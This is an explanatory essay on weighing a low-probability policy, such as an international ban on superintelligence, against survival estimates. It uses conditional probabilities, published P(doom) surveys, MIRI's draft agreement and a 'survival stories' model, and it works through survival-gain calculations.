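# How to weigh low-probability AI policies against estimates of human survival

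## The question, the policies and the survival estimates

Some AI researchers and campaigners want governments to slow or stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. They fear that such AI could kill everyone or leave people alive with no say over their future. The strongest measure they propose is an international ban, and even the people who drafted one admit that governments are not yet willing to adopt it. Anyone deciding whether to work for a ban or fund a campaign for one has to weigh a large possible benefit against a small chance of getting it.

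People can agree on a policy's chance of success and still disagree about whether it is worth pursuing. Suppose Anna and Ben both give a ban a 5 percent chance of saving humanity. Anna calls the ban hopeless because she thinks humanity has about a 95 percent chance of surviving, mostly thanks to technical research and ordinary regulation, so working on a ban with a 5 percent chance looks to her like a poor use of anyone's time. Ben puts humanity's chance of survival at only 10 percent. The ban accounts for half of that, so he calls it the best chance there is. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. They disagree because Anna expects much more from the alternatives to the ban than Ben does.

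Anna's 95 percent and Ben's 10 percent are survival estimates, the probabilities they give that AI will not cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. Researchers more often state the probability of catastrophe, which they call P(doom). The two add up to 100 percent if they refer to the same outcome and period.

### Terms from probability

The probability of a single event, such as the adoption of a treaty in the next decade, expresses a person's confidence that it will happen, because nobody can rerun the decade many times and count how often it does. If a forecaster with good judgment gives 5 percent to each of twenty proposals, about one should pass.

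A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given that B is true. In an example with 100 equally likely futures, governments sign a treaty in 20, and humanity survives in 16 of those 20. Humanity also survives in 40 of the 80 futures without a treaty. P(survival | treaty) is then 16/20, or 80 percent, and P(survival | no treaty) is 40/80, or 50 percent. The overall survival estimate is 56 percent, which already accounts for the chance of a treaty. The order of the terms also matters, since P(treaty | survival) is 16/56, or about 29 percent.

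Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. A rise from 10 to 15 percent is a rise of 5 percentage points, although it is also a 50 percent increase. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a 5 percent chance means odds of 1 to 19. Expected value is the sum of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If a campaign has a 5 percent chance of raising the probability of survival by 40 percentage points, and otherwise changes nothing, its expected gain is 0.05 × 40, or 2 percentage points.

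### The main policy routes

Through domestic regulation, a government can make companies get a licence before training a large model, require safety tests, or block a release, but developers in other countries remain free to carry on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

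A pause is meant to halt or slow the most advanced AI work temporarily, so that safety research can catch up. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. One detailed proposal is "AI 2040: Plan A", from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. According to the newsletter writer gcoleman86, in *The OpenAI Whistleblower*, the plan has the United States and China agree by 2029 on full transparency about frontier AI, and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, presents this as what he hopes will happen, not what he predicts. Richard Ngo, who helped to shape the plan, has criticised it for underestimating domestic politics.

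A ban prohibits the development of superintelligence and has no fixed end date. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish from a long pause, because its drafters may specify conditions for lifting it.

### A draft agreement to ban superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, published a full draft of such a ban in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computer. Member states would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate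 that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would prohibit repeating a training run that a company had already completed by 2025.

A limit on computation alone would become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for four years, a result that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take little more than 10²². The draft therefore restricts research as well. The restricted areas listed in MIRI's *Summary* include more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Medical diagnosis and other narrow applications would still be allowed.

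To check compliance, states would monitor AI chips. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the machines. States would also trace chips through the supply chain and electricity use, interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and request inspections at short notice. The United States and China would each run their own intelligence checks because neither would trust the other's assurances.

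The United States and China have to join first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both stopped without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership and provides for export controls and sanctions against holdouts, with cyber or military action as a last resort. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, left most decisions to a majority vote in a council of fifteen states. The 2025 agreement starts with a council of two that decides unanimously, so fewer governments have to agree at the outset, but either one can block any later decision.

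Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, cost industry money, end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also write that the political will for it does not yet exist. They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. They propose building up to the agreement from smaller steps, such as sharing information. MIRI adds that political will has often been missing for a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and names a near miss or a surge of public concern as possible triggers. This explains how the chance of an agreement could rise, but not how likely such a trigger is.

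### What counts as success

"A 5 percent chance of success" for an AI policy can refer to at least four events: governments pass the law or sign the treaty, companies and states obey it, it lasts as long as the danger does, or humanity survives because of it.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a policy can be adopted and endure without being fully obeyed. It entered into force in 1970, its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995, and it now has 191 members. But as the notes to the draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies point out, India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and did the same. Observers still generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies holds that this record would not be good enough for a superintelligence treaty, because even one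 superintelligence, built by one state outside the treaty, would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

Keeping the agreement in force is a separate problem. MIRI's draft allows a state to withdraw with twelve months' notice. Scher and colleagues say the agreement might fail because of secret projects run by states inside or outside it, and that leaders who suspect such a project may be tempted to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

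It is even harder to establish that humanity would survive because of the ban, since it might survive under a ban that made no difference. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that present systems are nowhere near a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. If no one can build superintelligence anyway, states could adopt a ban, keep it for a century and survive for some other reason. So when Anna and Ben say "5 percent", one may mean the chance that states sign a ban, and the other the chance that the ban saves humanity, which is harder to achieve.

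### Published survival estimates

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* converts an older estimate by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years, into an 80 to 90 percent chance of survival. The subtraction is correct if only extinction counts. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from two other outcomes: a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen while people remain alive and even prosperous. They give no probability for any of the three. An estimate of extinction alone leaves out the other two ways of losing the future, so subtracting it from 100 percent gives a survival estimate that is too high.

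The largest recent set of answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The group asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the 2023 wording quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median estimate of 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and a mean of 18.3 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the respondents said 1 percent or less and another quarter said 25 percent or more.

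Doubts about the survey concern both who answered it and what it asked. About 10 percent of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts believes that staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented among the 1,580 whose answers it analysed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective for granted. AI Impacts partly addresses this objection in its *FAQ*. The group assigned three wordings at random, one of them with a limit of a hundred years, and in 2023 each produced a median of 5 or 10 percent. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one wording, but that finding does not address the complaint that all three raise the same fear.

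Individual researchers gave new figures in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. L.A. Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reported an estimate that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, gave in reply to him. Hinton gave the BBC a figure that he called "not an unreasonable estimate", but said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Aaj Tak's Hindi news report *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* carried a much higher number from Marcus Williams, of OpenAI's safety oversight team. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk"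 of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

| Who and when | Chance of catastrophe | Outcome | Period | Allows for future policy? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% (median) | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | None given | Not stated | Portfolio |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026, if AI progress is slow | 2% (median) | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Left to each forecaster | Forecasting Research Institute |
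| The same panel, if AI progress is rapid | 10% (median) | As above | By 2100 | Left to each forecaster | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Marcus Williams, September 2026 | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No: assumes no regulation or slowdown | Aaj Tak |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2026 | 70% | Everyone dead, or something close to it | None given | Refers to the "current path"; otherwise not stated | gcoleman86 |
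| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Not stated | L.A. Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Not stated | International Business Times |

The expert panel's figures are not strictly survival estimates, because most people would live through a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the population, and a permanent loss of control without mass deaths would not count. The estimates in older lists vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from under 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that the people quoted define doom differently and that their estimates depend heavily on how they expect institutions to respond.

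Williams is unusual in saying what he assumes about that response. He considers regulation and a slowdown both still quite possible, so if he thinks they would help, his overall estimate must be below 70 percent. Experts' answers can shift a good deal with this assumption. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. When the same experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures, only five stayed above 10 percent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. These harms fall far short of extinction, however.

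Forecasters may also assume future policy without saying so. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel wrote that they expected early disasters to bring protective rules before a tenth of humanity had died. A reader of Hanania's article argued that low estimates don't show that regulation is unnecessary, because the people who gave them may be expecting regulation. The AI researchers' median of 10 percent may already include a fair chance of strict rules. If so, the risk without such rules is higher than 10 percent, and anyone who uses the median as the risk without a ban will undervalue the ban.

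## How much a policy adds to the chance of survival

A survival estimate covers every way in which humanity might survive. A ban is only one of them, so the estimate alone does not show how much a ban would help. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne break the total down by asking what would have to happen for humanity to survive and estimating each possibility separately. Much earlier work asked how AI might destroy humanity.

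### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Ban: humanity prohibits the research that would lead to extremely powerful AI. (Their own name for this story is "cultural plateau".)
- Alignment: people build extremely powerful AI, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
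- Oversight: people build extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals, but they can reliably detect and disable it.

"Extremely powerful" means powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. That includes superintelligence, but also cases such as millions of AI systems of roughly human ability that control weapons and much of the economy. The period is a few thousand years. Humanity fails to survive if it dies out, if its numbers stay drastically lower for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. A world in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom still counts as survival. Anyone who counts that world as doom would have a higher P(doom) than this definition gives.

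Cappelen and colleagues see serious obstacles to all four stories. They think a technical plateau is unlikely because AI has improved quickly and is attracting so much money and talent. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but each developer gains from continuing while others bear most of the risk. Alignment may fail because powerful AI systems could come into conflict with people over scarce resources or control. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years against systems that keep improving, and even small risks add up over that time.

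The four stories act as successive layers of protection, and AI destroys humanity only if every layer fails:

P(doom) = P(no plateau) × P(no ban | no plateau) × P(no alignment | no plateau or ban) × P(no oversight | no plateau, ban or alignment)

Every factor after the first is a conditional probability. For the third, a forecaster assumes that extremely powerful AI is possible and that nobody has banned it, then estimates how likely alignment is to fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing four coins in turn, each with its own bias. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. If the coins are fair, P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent.

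They work out P(doom) for five invented characters. In the table below, the last row is an addition and gives the survival estimate.

| Chance of success if the earlier stories fail | Strong optimist | Pessimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Ban | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Alignment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
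| Oversight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| P(doom) | 0.0001 | 0.6561 | 0.0625 | 0.216 | 0.4788 |
| Survival | 99.99% | 34.39% | 93.75% | 78.4% | 52.12% |

The original caption mistakenly describes multiplying the chances of success, but the results are correct because Cappelen and colleagues multiplied the chances of failure. For the alignment fan, P(doom) is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. They also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance, which puts P(doom) between 32 and 81 percent. They print 24 percent for the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

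They also write, mistakenly, that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That figure is the ratio of their chances of destruction, 65.61 percent for the pessimist and 0.01 percent for the optimist. Their chances of survival are 34.39 and 99.99 percent, so the optimist's is only about 2.9 times as high. The distinction matters for policy because a policy can raise the chance of survival only by removing danger. A perfect policy could add almost 66 percentage points by the pessimist's estimate, but only a hundredth of a point by the strong optimist's.

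Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is overconfident and that P(doom) is at least about 5 percent. To show how much confidence a lower figure requires, they suppose an 80 percent chance that a plateau or a ban saves humanity, which leaves 20 percent of futures in which extremely powerful AI arrives. P(doom) is then below 5 percent only if alignment or oversight would save humanity in more than three quarters of those futures.

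This reasoning depends on having a complete list of stories. The philosopher Dung points out that a missing story makes P(doom) too high. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them at odds with human goals, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He thinks adding a story called "anything else" would not solve the problem, since nobody can give a sensible probability to scenarios they have not thought of. In a published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound for P(doom) and are happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story. They doubt that they have overestimated the danger by much, because they think their stories cover most of the plausible ways to survive.

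Grossi (2025) shows in *What are the odds?* how sensitive the result is to such additions. If every story has a 50 percent chance, one extra story halves P(doom) from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent, and four extra stories reduce it to 0.4 percent. Dung suggests also listing ways AI could destroy humanity and adding up their probabilities. That list will also be incomplete, so it gives a lower bound, and the true figure should lie between the two estimates. Overlooking a way to survive makes a ban look more valuable than it is.

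### The survival gain

Let p be the probability that a policy succeeds. Humanity can survive in a future where the policy succeeds or in one where it fails, so

P(survival) = p × P(survival | success) + (1 − p) × P(survival | failure)

Suppose a campaign raises p and changes nothing else. It turns some futures in which the policy would have failed into futures in which it succeeds. In those futures, the chance of survival changes from P(survival | failure) to P(survival | success). Everywhere else it stays the same. Therefore

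survival gain = change in p × [P(survival | success) − P(survival | failure)]

A hypothetical campaign raises the chance of a ban from 4 to 10 percent. The table shows its effect under two views of the danger.

| Hypothetical view | Survival with a ban | Survival without a ban | Overall survival before the campaign | Overall survival after the campaign | Survival gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 80% | 20% | 22.4% | 26.0% | 3.6 points |
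| Low danger | 98% | 95% | 95.12% | 95.3% | 0.18 points |

The campaign raises the chance of a ban by the same amount in both rows, but it adds twenty times as much to the chance of survival in the first row, because a ban there improves that chance by 60 points rather than 3. In both rows, there is still a 90% chance that no ban passes after the campaign.

"Success" must mean the same thing throughout the formula. If p is the chance that governments sign a treaty, P(survival | success) must be the chance of survival once they have signed, including futures in which some of them cheat. If p is the chance that governments sign the treaty, obey it and keep it in force, p will be lower and P(survival | success) higher. Either definition works, but combining the chance of signing with the chance of survival under a perfectly enforced treaty overstates how much the treaty adds to the chance of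 survival.

A policy with a good chance of success can also add very little to the chance of survival. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues imagine that unrest over lost jobs leads to a ban on AI development in Europe alone, which might have no effect on the rules in the United States or China. If a European ban raised the chance of survival by 1 percentage point, a campaign that made the ban 20 points more likely would add 0.2 points. Making a worldwide ban 1 point more likely would add 0.6 points in the high-danger example above.

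### What a ban adds to the other routes

The alignment fan's column shows why counting the futures in which a ban saves humanity overstates the ban's contribution. Out of 1,000 futures, a technical plateau saves humanity in 100. A ban saves it in 180, which is 20 percent of the remaining 900. Alignment saves it in 360 of the 720 futures still left, and oversight saves it in 144 of the final 360. AI destroys humanity in the other 216.

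A ban is the first story to save humanity in 180 of 1,000 futures, or 18 percent. If a ban were impossible, alignment would still save 90 of those 180 futures and oversight would save another 36. The other 54 would end in destruction, so removing the ban lowers the chance of survival by 5.4 points, from 78.4 to 73 percent.

Cappelen and colleagues compare this kind of overlap to a castaway waiting on an island, where two companies may each send a boat. If both boats arrive and the castaway boards the first, people can disagree about whether the second company also deserves credit for the rescue. The estimated chance of rescue depends on how likely the second company is to send a boat when the first does not, regardless of who deserves credit. Similarly, a campaigner who wants to know what the first boat adds can ask how often it would come when the second would not.

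In the survival-stories model, a successful ban always saves humanity. It makes a difference only in futures where all three other stories would fail. When a campaign makes a ban more likely, the formula for the survival gain therefore becomes

survival gain = change in the ban's chance × P(the other three stories all fail)

Here the ban's chance is the one in the table, the chance of a ban if there is no technical plateau. Raising it by 5 percentage points for each character, and leaving everything else as it is, gives these results:

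| Character | Chance that the other three stories all fail | Survival gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 72.9% | 3.6 points |
| Ban fan | 68.4% | 3.4 points |
| Alignment fan | 27% | 1.35 points |
| Moderate optimist | 12.5% | 0.6 points |
| Strong optimist | 0.1% | 0.005 points |

The pessimist gains most from an extra 5 points, although the pessimist gives a ban only a 10 percent chance and the ban fan gives it 30 percent. A ban's existing chance does not affect the value of those points. It may well affect how hard they are to win, but that depends on politics and belongs in the estimate of what a campaign can change.

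A low-probability policy is more valuable if the other routes to survival are less likely to work, because humanity would have survived anyway in fewer of the cases where the policy succeeds. On the strong optimist's estimates, a plateau, alignment or oversight would have saved humanity without a ban in 999 of every 1,000 cases where a ban comes about, compared with only 271 on the pessimist's.

The same reasoning settles the disagreement between Anna and Ben, who put overall survival at 95 and 10 percent but both gave a ban a 5 percent chance of saving humanity. If a ban that succeeds guarantees survival, Anna must think that humanity has a 94.7 percent chance without one, since 5 + 0.95 × 94.7 is about 95. The same calculation gives 5.3 percent for Ben. Raising the ban's chance of success by one percentage point therefore adds about 0.053 points to the chance of survival in Anna's view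 and 0.947 points in Ben's, or about 18 times as much.

Pessimism about survival makes a ban more valuable only to people who still expect the ban to work. Someone who expects secret projects to defeat any treaty might put survival at 5 percent with a ban and 3 percent without one. This person is even more pessimistic than Ben, but by their estimates, raising the chance of a ban by one percentage point adds only 0.02 points to the chance of survival, less than it does for Anna. A ban is most valuable to people who think humanity would probably survive with it and probably not without it.

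Published estimates seldom give separate figures for different policies. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) is an exception. It puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, which involves an international agreement, and at 75 percent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk, a difference of 68 percentage points. Even so, Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. Greenblatt also stresses the role of AI companies' leaders and staff.

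A large difference in risk between plans has to be multiplied by how much people can change the probability of getting the safer one. That change may be small for an international agreement, so the policy may add little to the chance of survival. If an agreement fails, the world may end up with a plan between Plan A and Plan E, so P(survival | failure) has to be an average over all the alternatives to Plan A, weighted by how likely each one is. Subtracting the chance of survival under Plan E from the chance under Plan A would overstate what the agreement adds.

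### Setting a policy's chance against P(doom)

A 5 percent chance of a ban is an estimate of what governments will do, while a P(doom) of 50 percent is an estimate of what will happen to humanity. Humanity might perish despite a ban or survive without one. It therefore doesn't follow from these two figures that a ban could solve only a tenth of the problem, or that it is too unlikely to matter given so great a danger.

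P(doom) does limit what a policy can achieve. If a ban guaranteed survival, AI could destroy humanity only in futures without one. P(doom | no ban) would then equal P(doom) divided by 1 − p, and the survival gain would be

change in p × P(doom) / (1 − p)

If P(doom) is 10 percent, the median among the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed, the campaign that raises the chance of a ban from 4 to 10 percent increases the chance of survival by 0.06 × 10 / 0.96, or about 0.6 points. If P(doom) is 70 percent, the gain is about 4.4 points. These figures are upper limits because they assume that a ban guarantees survival, which no real ban does. They can still be used to check claims about the campaign. For example, if P(doom) is 10 percent, a claimed gain of 3 points must be wrong.

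### Counting the policy twice

In the treaty example from the first section, the overall survival estimate of 56 percent already included a 20 percent chance of a treaty that would raise the chance of survival from 50 to 80 percent. That possibility accounts for 6 of the 56 points, because 0.2 × (80 − 50) is 6. Someone who adds another 6 points to the 56 percent for the treaty counts it twice and gets 62 percent.

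A less obvious form of the same mistake makes the treaty look less useful than it is. Suppose a campaign could raise the chance of a treaty from 20 to 30 percent. The survival gain is 0.1 × (80 − 50), or 3 points. Someone who mistakes the overall estimate of 56 percent for the chance of survival without a treaty will calculate 0.1 × (80 − 56), or 2.4 points. This error grows with the chance of the policy, so it is small for unlikely policies. With a 2 percent chance of a treaty, the overall estimate would be 50.6 percent, only 0.6 points above the chance of survival without one.

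Anyone who knows the overall estimate, the chance of the policy and the chance of survival if it succeeds can work out the missing number:

P(survival | failure) = [P(survival) − p × P(survival | success)] / (1 − p)

In the example, this is (56 − 16) / 0.8, or 50 percent. The calculation works only if p is the value the forecaster had in mind, which most forecasters do not state. It is better to ask them directly how likely survival would be with the policy and without it. Cappelen and colleagues similarly suggest in a footnote that, for choosing a strategy, the chance of doom given that strategy may be more relevant than the overall chance, which already contains assumptions about what people will choose.

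Supporters of a policy can also double-count their own effect on its chance of adoption. If a forecaster gives a ban a 10 percent chance because a strong campaign is already under way, that estimate includes the campaign's effect, and the campaign's supporters cannot add it again. They need to estimate the chance the ban would have had without them, and should count only the difference between that and 10 percent.

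### Routes that depend on one another

The rule for P(doom) remains correct when one story's success affects another's, because each factor is conditional on the earlier failures. People make mistakes when they estimate each story separately and multiply the results as if the stories were independent. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50 percent chance of success. The chance that both fail is 25 percent if they are independent, but 50 percent if they always succeed or fail together. In the second case, a ban adds twice as much to the chance of survival.

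Grossi argues that alignment and oversight are in fact closely linked. People will probably need AI to monitor powerful AI, and an AI monitor is of little use if nobody knows how to align it. Grossi starts from the moderate optimist's 50 percent for every story and assumes that half of oversight's chance comes from methods that need aligned AI. These methods are useless once alignment has failed, so the chance of oversight drops from 50 to 25 percent, and P(doom) rises from 6.25 to about 9.4 percent. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is an increase of half.)

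A ban can serve as a crude form of oversight, since it stops dangerous systems before anyone has to control them. Grossi therefore divides oversight's 50 percent equally among methods that need alignment, methods that need a ban, and methods that need neither. Only the last group still works if both alignment and a ban have failed, so oversight's chance of success in that case is about 17 percent, and P(doom) is 10.4 percent. For the moderate optimist, raising a ban's chance of success by 5 percentage points would then raise the chance of survival by about 1 point, rather than 0.6.

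The equal shares are arbitrary, and Grossi admits that the principle behind them, treating possibilities alike when nothing favours any of them, is controversial. A forecaster who imagined alignment failing before estimating oversight may also have already allowed for the link between the two. Grossi's figures are best read as an illustration of how much the answer can change when a forecaster has not allowed for it.

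Safety work can also lower the chance of a ban. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which, by 2030, an AI system is capable of destroying a small city, but safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, no one halts AI development. In 2040, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further research in time.

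Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing a particular accident spares its victims and may hardly change the chance of a ban. They recommend preparing to use any accident that occurs to win support for a ban, and they add in a reply to critics that nothing in this proposal supports causing an accident. But the story shows that a forecaster who raises the chance of oversight in the table may also have to lower the chance of a ban.

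Attempting a ban can in turn weaken the other routes. In Grossi's scenario, governments move towards a ban after an alarming accident, and AI research loses its funding. Someone builds powerful AI anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself. By then, oversight methods are out of date and less likely to work than if nobody had tried to impose a ban. Grossi suggests that something similar happened to nuclear power, where the loss of funding after major accidents slowed the development of safer reactors.

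If Grossi is right, a campaign can change P(survival | failure) as well as p, and the simple formula no longer holds. If the campaign in the high-danger example also reduced the chance of survival without a ban from 20 to 16 percent, the gain of 3.6 points would disappear, because the 4-point reduction applies in the 90 percent of futures where the ban still fails.

A policy can also look more effective than it is if the same thing makes both the policy and survival more likely. Imagine 100 futures, 50 with competent governments and 50 with incompetent ones. Competent governments adopt a ban in 10 futures, and humanity survives in 8 of those. In their other 40 futures, humanity survives in 28, because these governments also regulate AI well in other ways. Incompetent governments never adopt a ban, and humanity survives in only 10 of their 50 futures.

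In this example, humanity survives in 80 percent of the futures with a ban and in 38 of the 90 futures without one, or 42 percent. The ban did not cause most of this 38-point difference. Under competent governments, survival is 80 percent with a ban and 70 percent without, so adopting one adds only 10 points. If a campaign persuades competent governments to adopt a ban in 5 more futures, survival rises by 0.5 points, not the 1.9 points that the 38-point difference would suggest. The formula should use the chance of survival in the same futures with and without the policy. Comparing futures where a ban is likely with those where it is unlikely gives the wrong answer.

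### Bans that fail or end

Governments may adopt a ban and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. To exclude such cases, Cappelen and colleagues count only bans that prevent dangerous AI for thousands of years. They are unsure whether any ban could do this, since no restriction that followed an accident has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years. A ban that lasts this long is much less likely than governments signing something, so a forecaster who enters the chance of a signature in the table's second row will overestimate the chance of survival.

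Their warning about oversight, that small risks add up, also applies to bans. A ban with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and a 0.004 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

Most people who propose bans and pauses have a shorter period in mind. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to hold until AI development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* holds that people can slow superintelligence down so that the world is ready, but cannot prevent it altogether. A temporary measure saves humanity only if something else works afterwards, so its value is in giving alignment and oversight a better chance.

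The table's numbers can show roughly how much that is worth. Suppose a pause raises the chance of alignment by 20 percentage points and leaves oversight unchanged. If there is no technical plateau, the alignment fan's chance of survival is then 82 percent with a pause, compared with 70 percent with neither a pause nor a ban. The chance of no plateau is 0.9, so making a pause 5 points more likely adds 0.05 × 0.9 × 12, or 0.54 points, to the chance of survival. Making a lasting ban 5 points more likely adds 1.35 points. The alignment fan should therefore prefer to work on a pause if the same effort would raise the chance of a pause by more than two and a half times as much as the chance of a ban.

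For the pessimist, the same pause raises the chance of survival from 19 to 37 percent, so making it 5 points more likely adds 0.81 points to the overall chance. Making a lasting ban 5 points more likely would add 3.6 points, about four and a half times as much. Pessimism about alignment and oversight makes a lasting ban far more attractive but adds much less to the appeal of a pause, because a pause helps only if alignment or oversight eventually succeeds.

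A pause may also break down before it achieves its purpose. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to the AI Futures Project's plan, in which the United States and China stop improving AI software around 2030 but keep building up computing power. Computing power reaches about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast. People would have far less time to notice and stop anything going wrong.

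Forethought grants that the extra computing power could also help make AI safer while the deal holds. Whether the plan raises the chance of survival depends on how likely the deal is to last until the safety work is done. A forecaster who counts signing the deal as success has to account for the chance of an early collapse in P(survival | success). If a collapse is likely enough, that figure could be lower than the chance of survival with no deal.

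## Estimating a policy's chance step by step

To calculate the survival gain, a forecaster needs to know p, the chance that the policy succeeds, and how much a campaign could change p. Governments have never tried to ban superintelligence, so forecasters have no past success rate to use. Many instead list the steps that would lead to a ban and estimate the chance of each.

### ControlAI's estimate

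ControlAI is an advocacy group that briefs politicians on the risk of human extinction from AI. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (April 2026), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put the chance of an international ban at about 10 percent if ControlAI had $50 million a year, and at about 30 percent with a budget of around $500 million. They argue that most politicians have never heard anyone explain the danger plainly. Because almost nobody wants to die, they also expect less resistance than campaigners on abortion or marijuana face.

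A footnote lists the main barriers they considered:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows very fast.
2. Its advertising and outreach do at least as well as its cautious estimates, for example in views per dollar.
3. The approach works at about $50 million a year, and ControlAI can keep raising that much if a ban takes longer than a year.
4. The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and in two or three other major countries.
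5. The governments that champion a ban understand the risk well enough that confused public debate does not lead them into ineffective measures.
6. An international ban follows. Either the major powers, including the United States and China, join it and try to enforce it worldwide, or a coalition without some of them is strong enough to deter everyone else.

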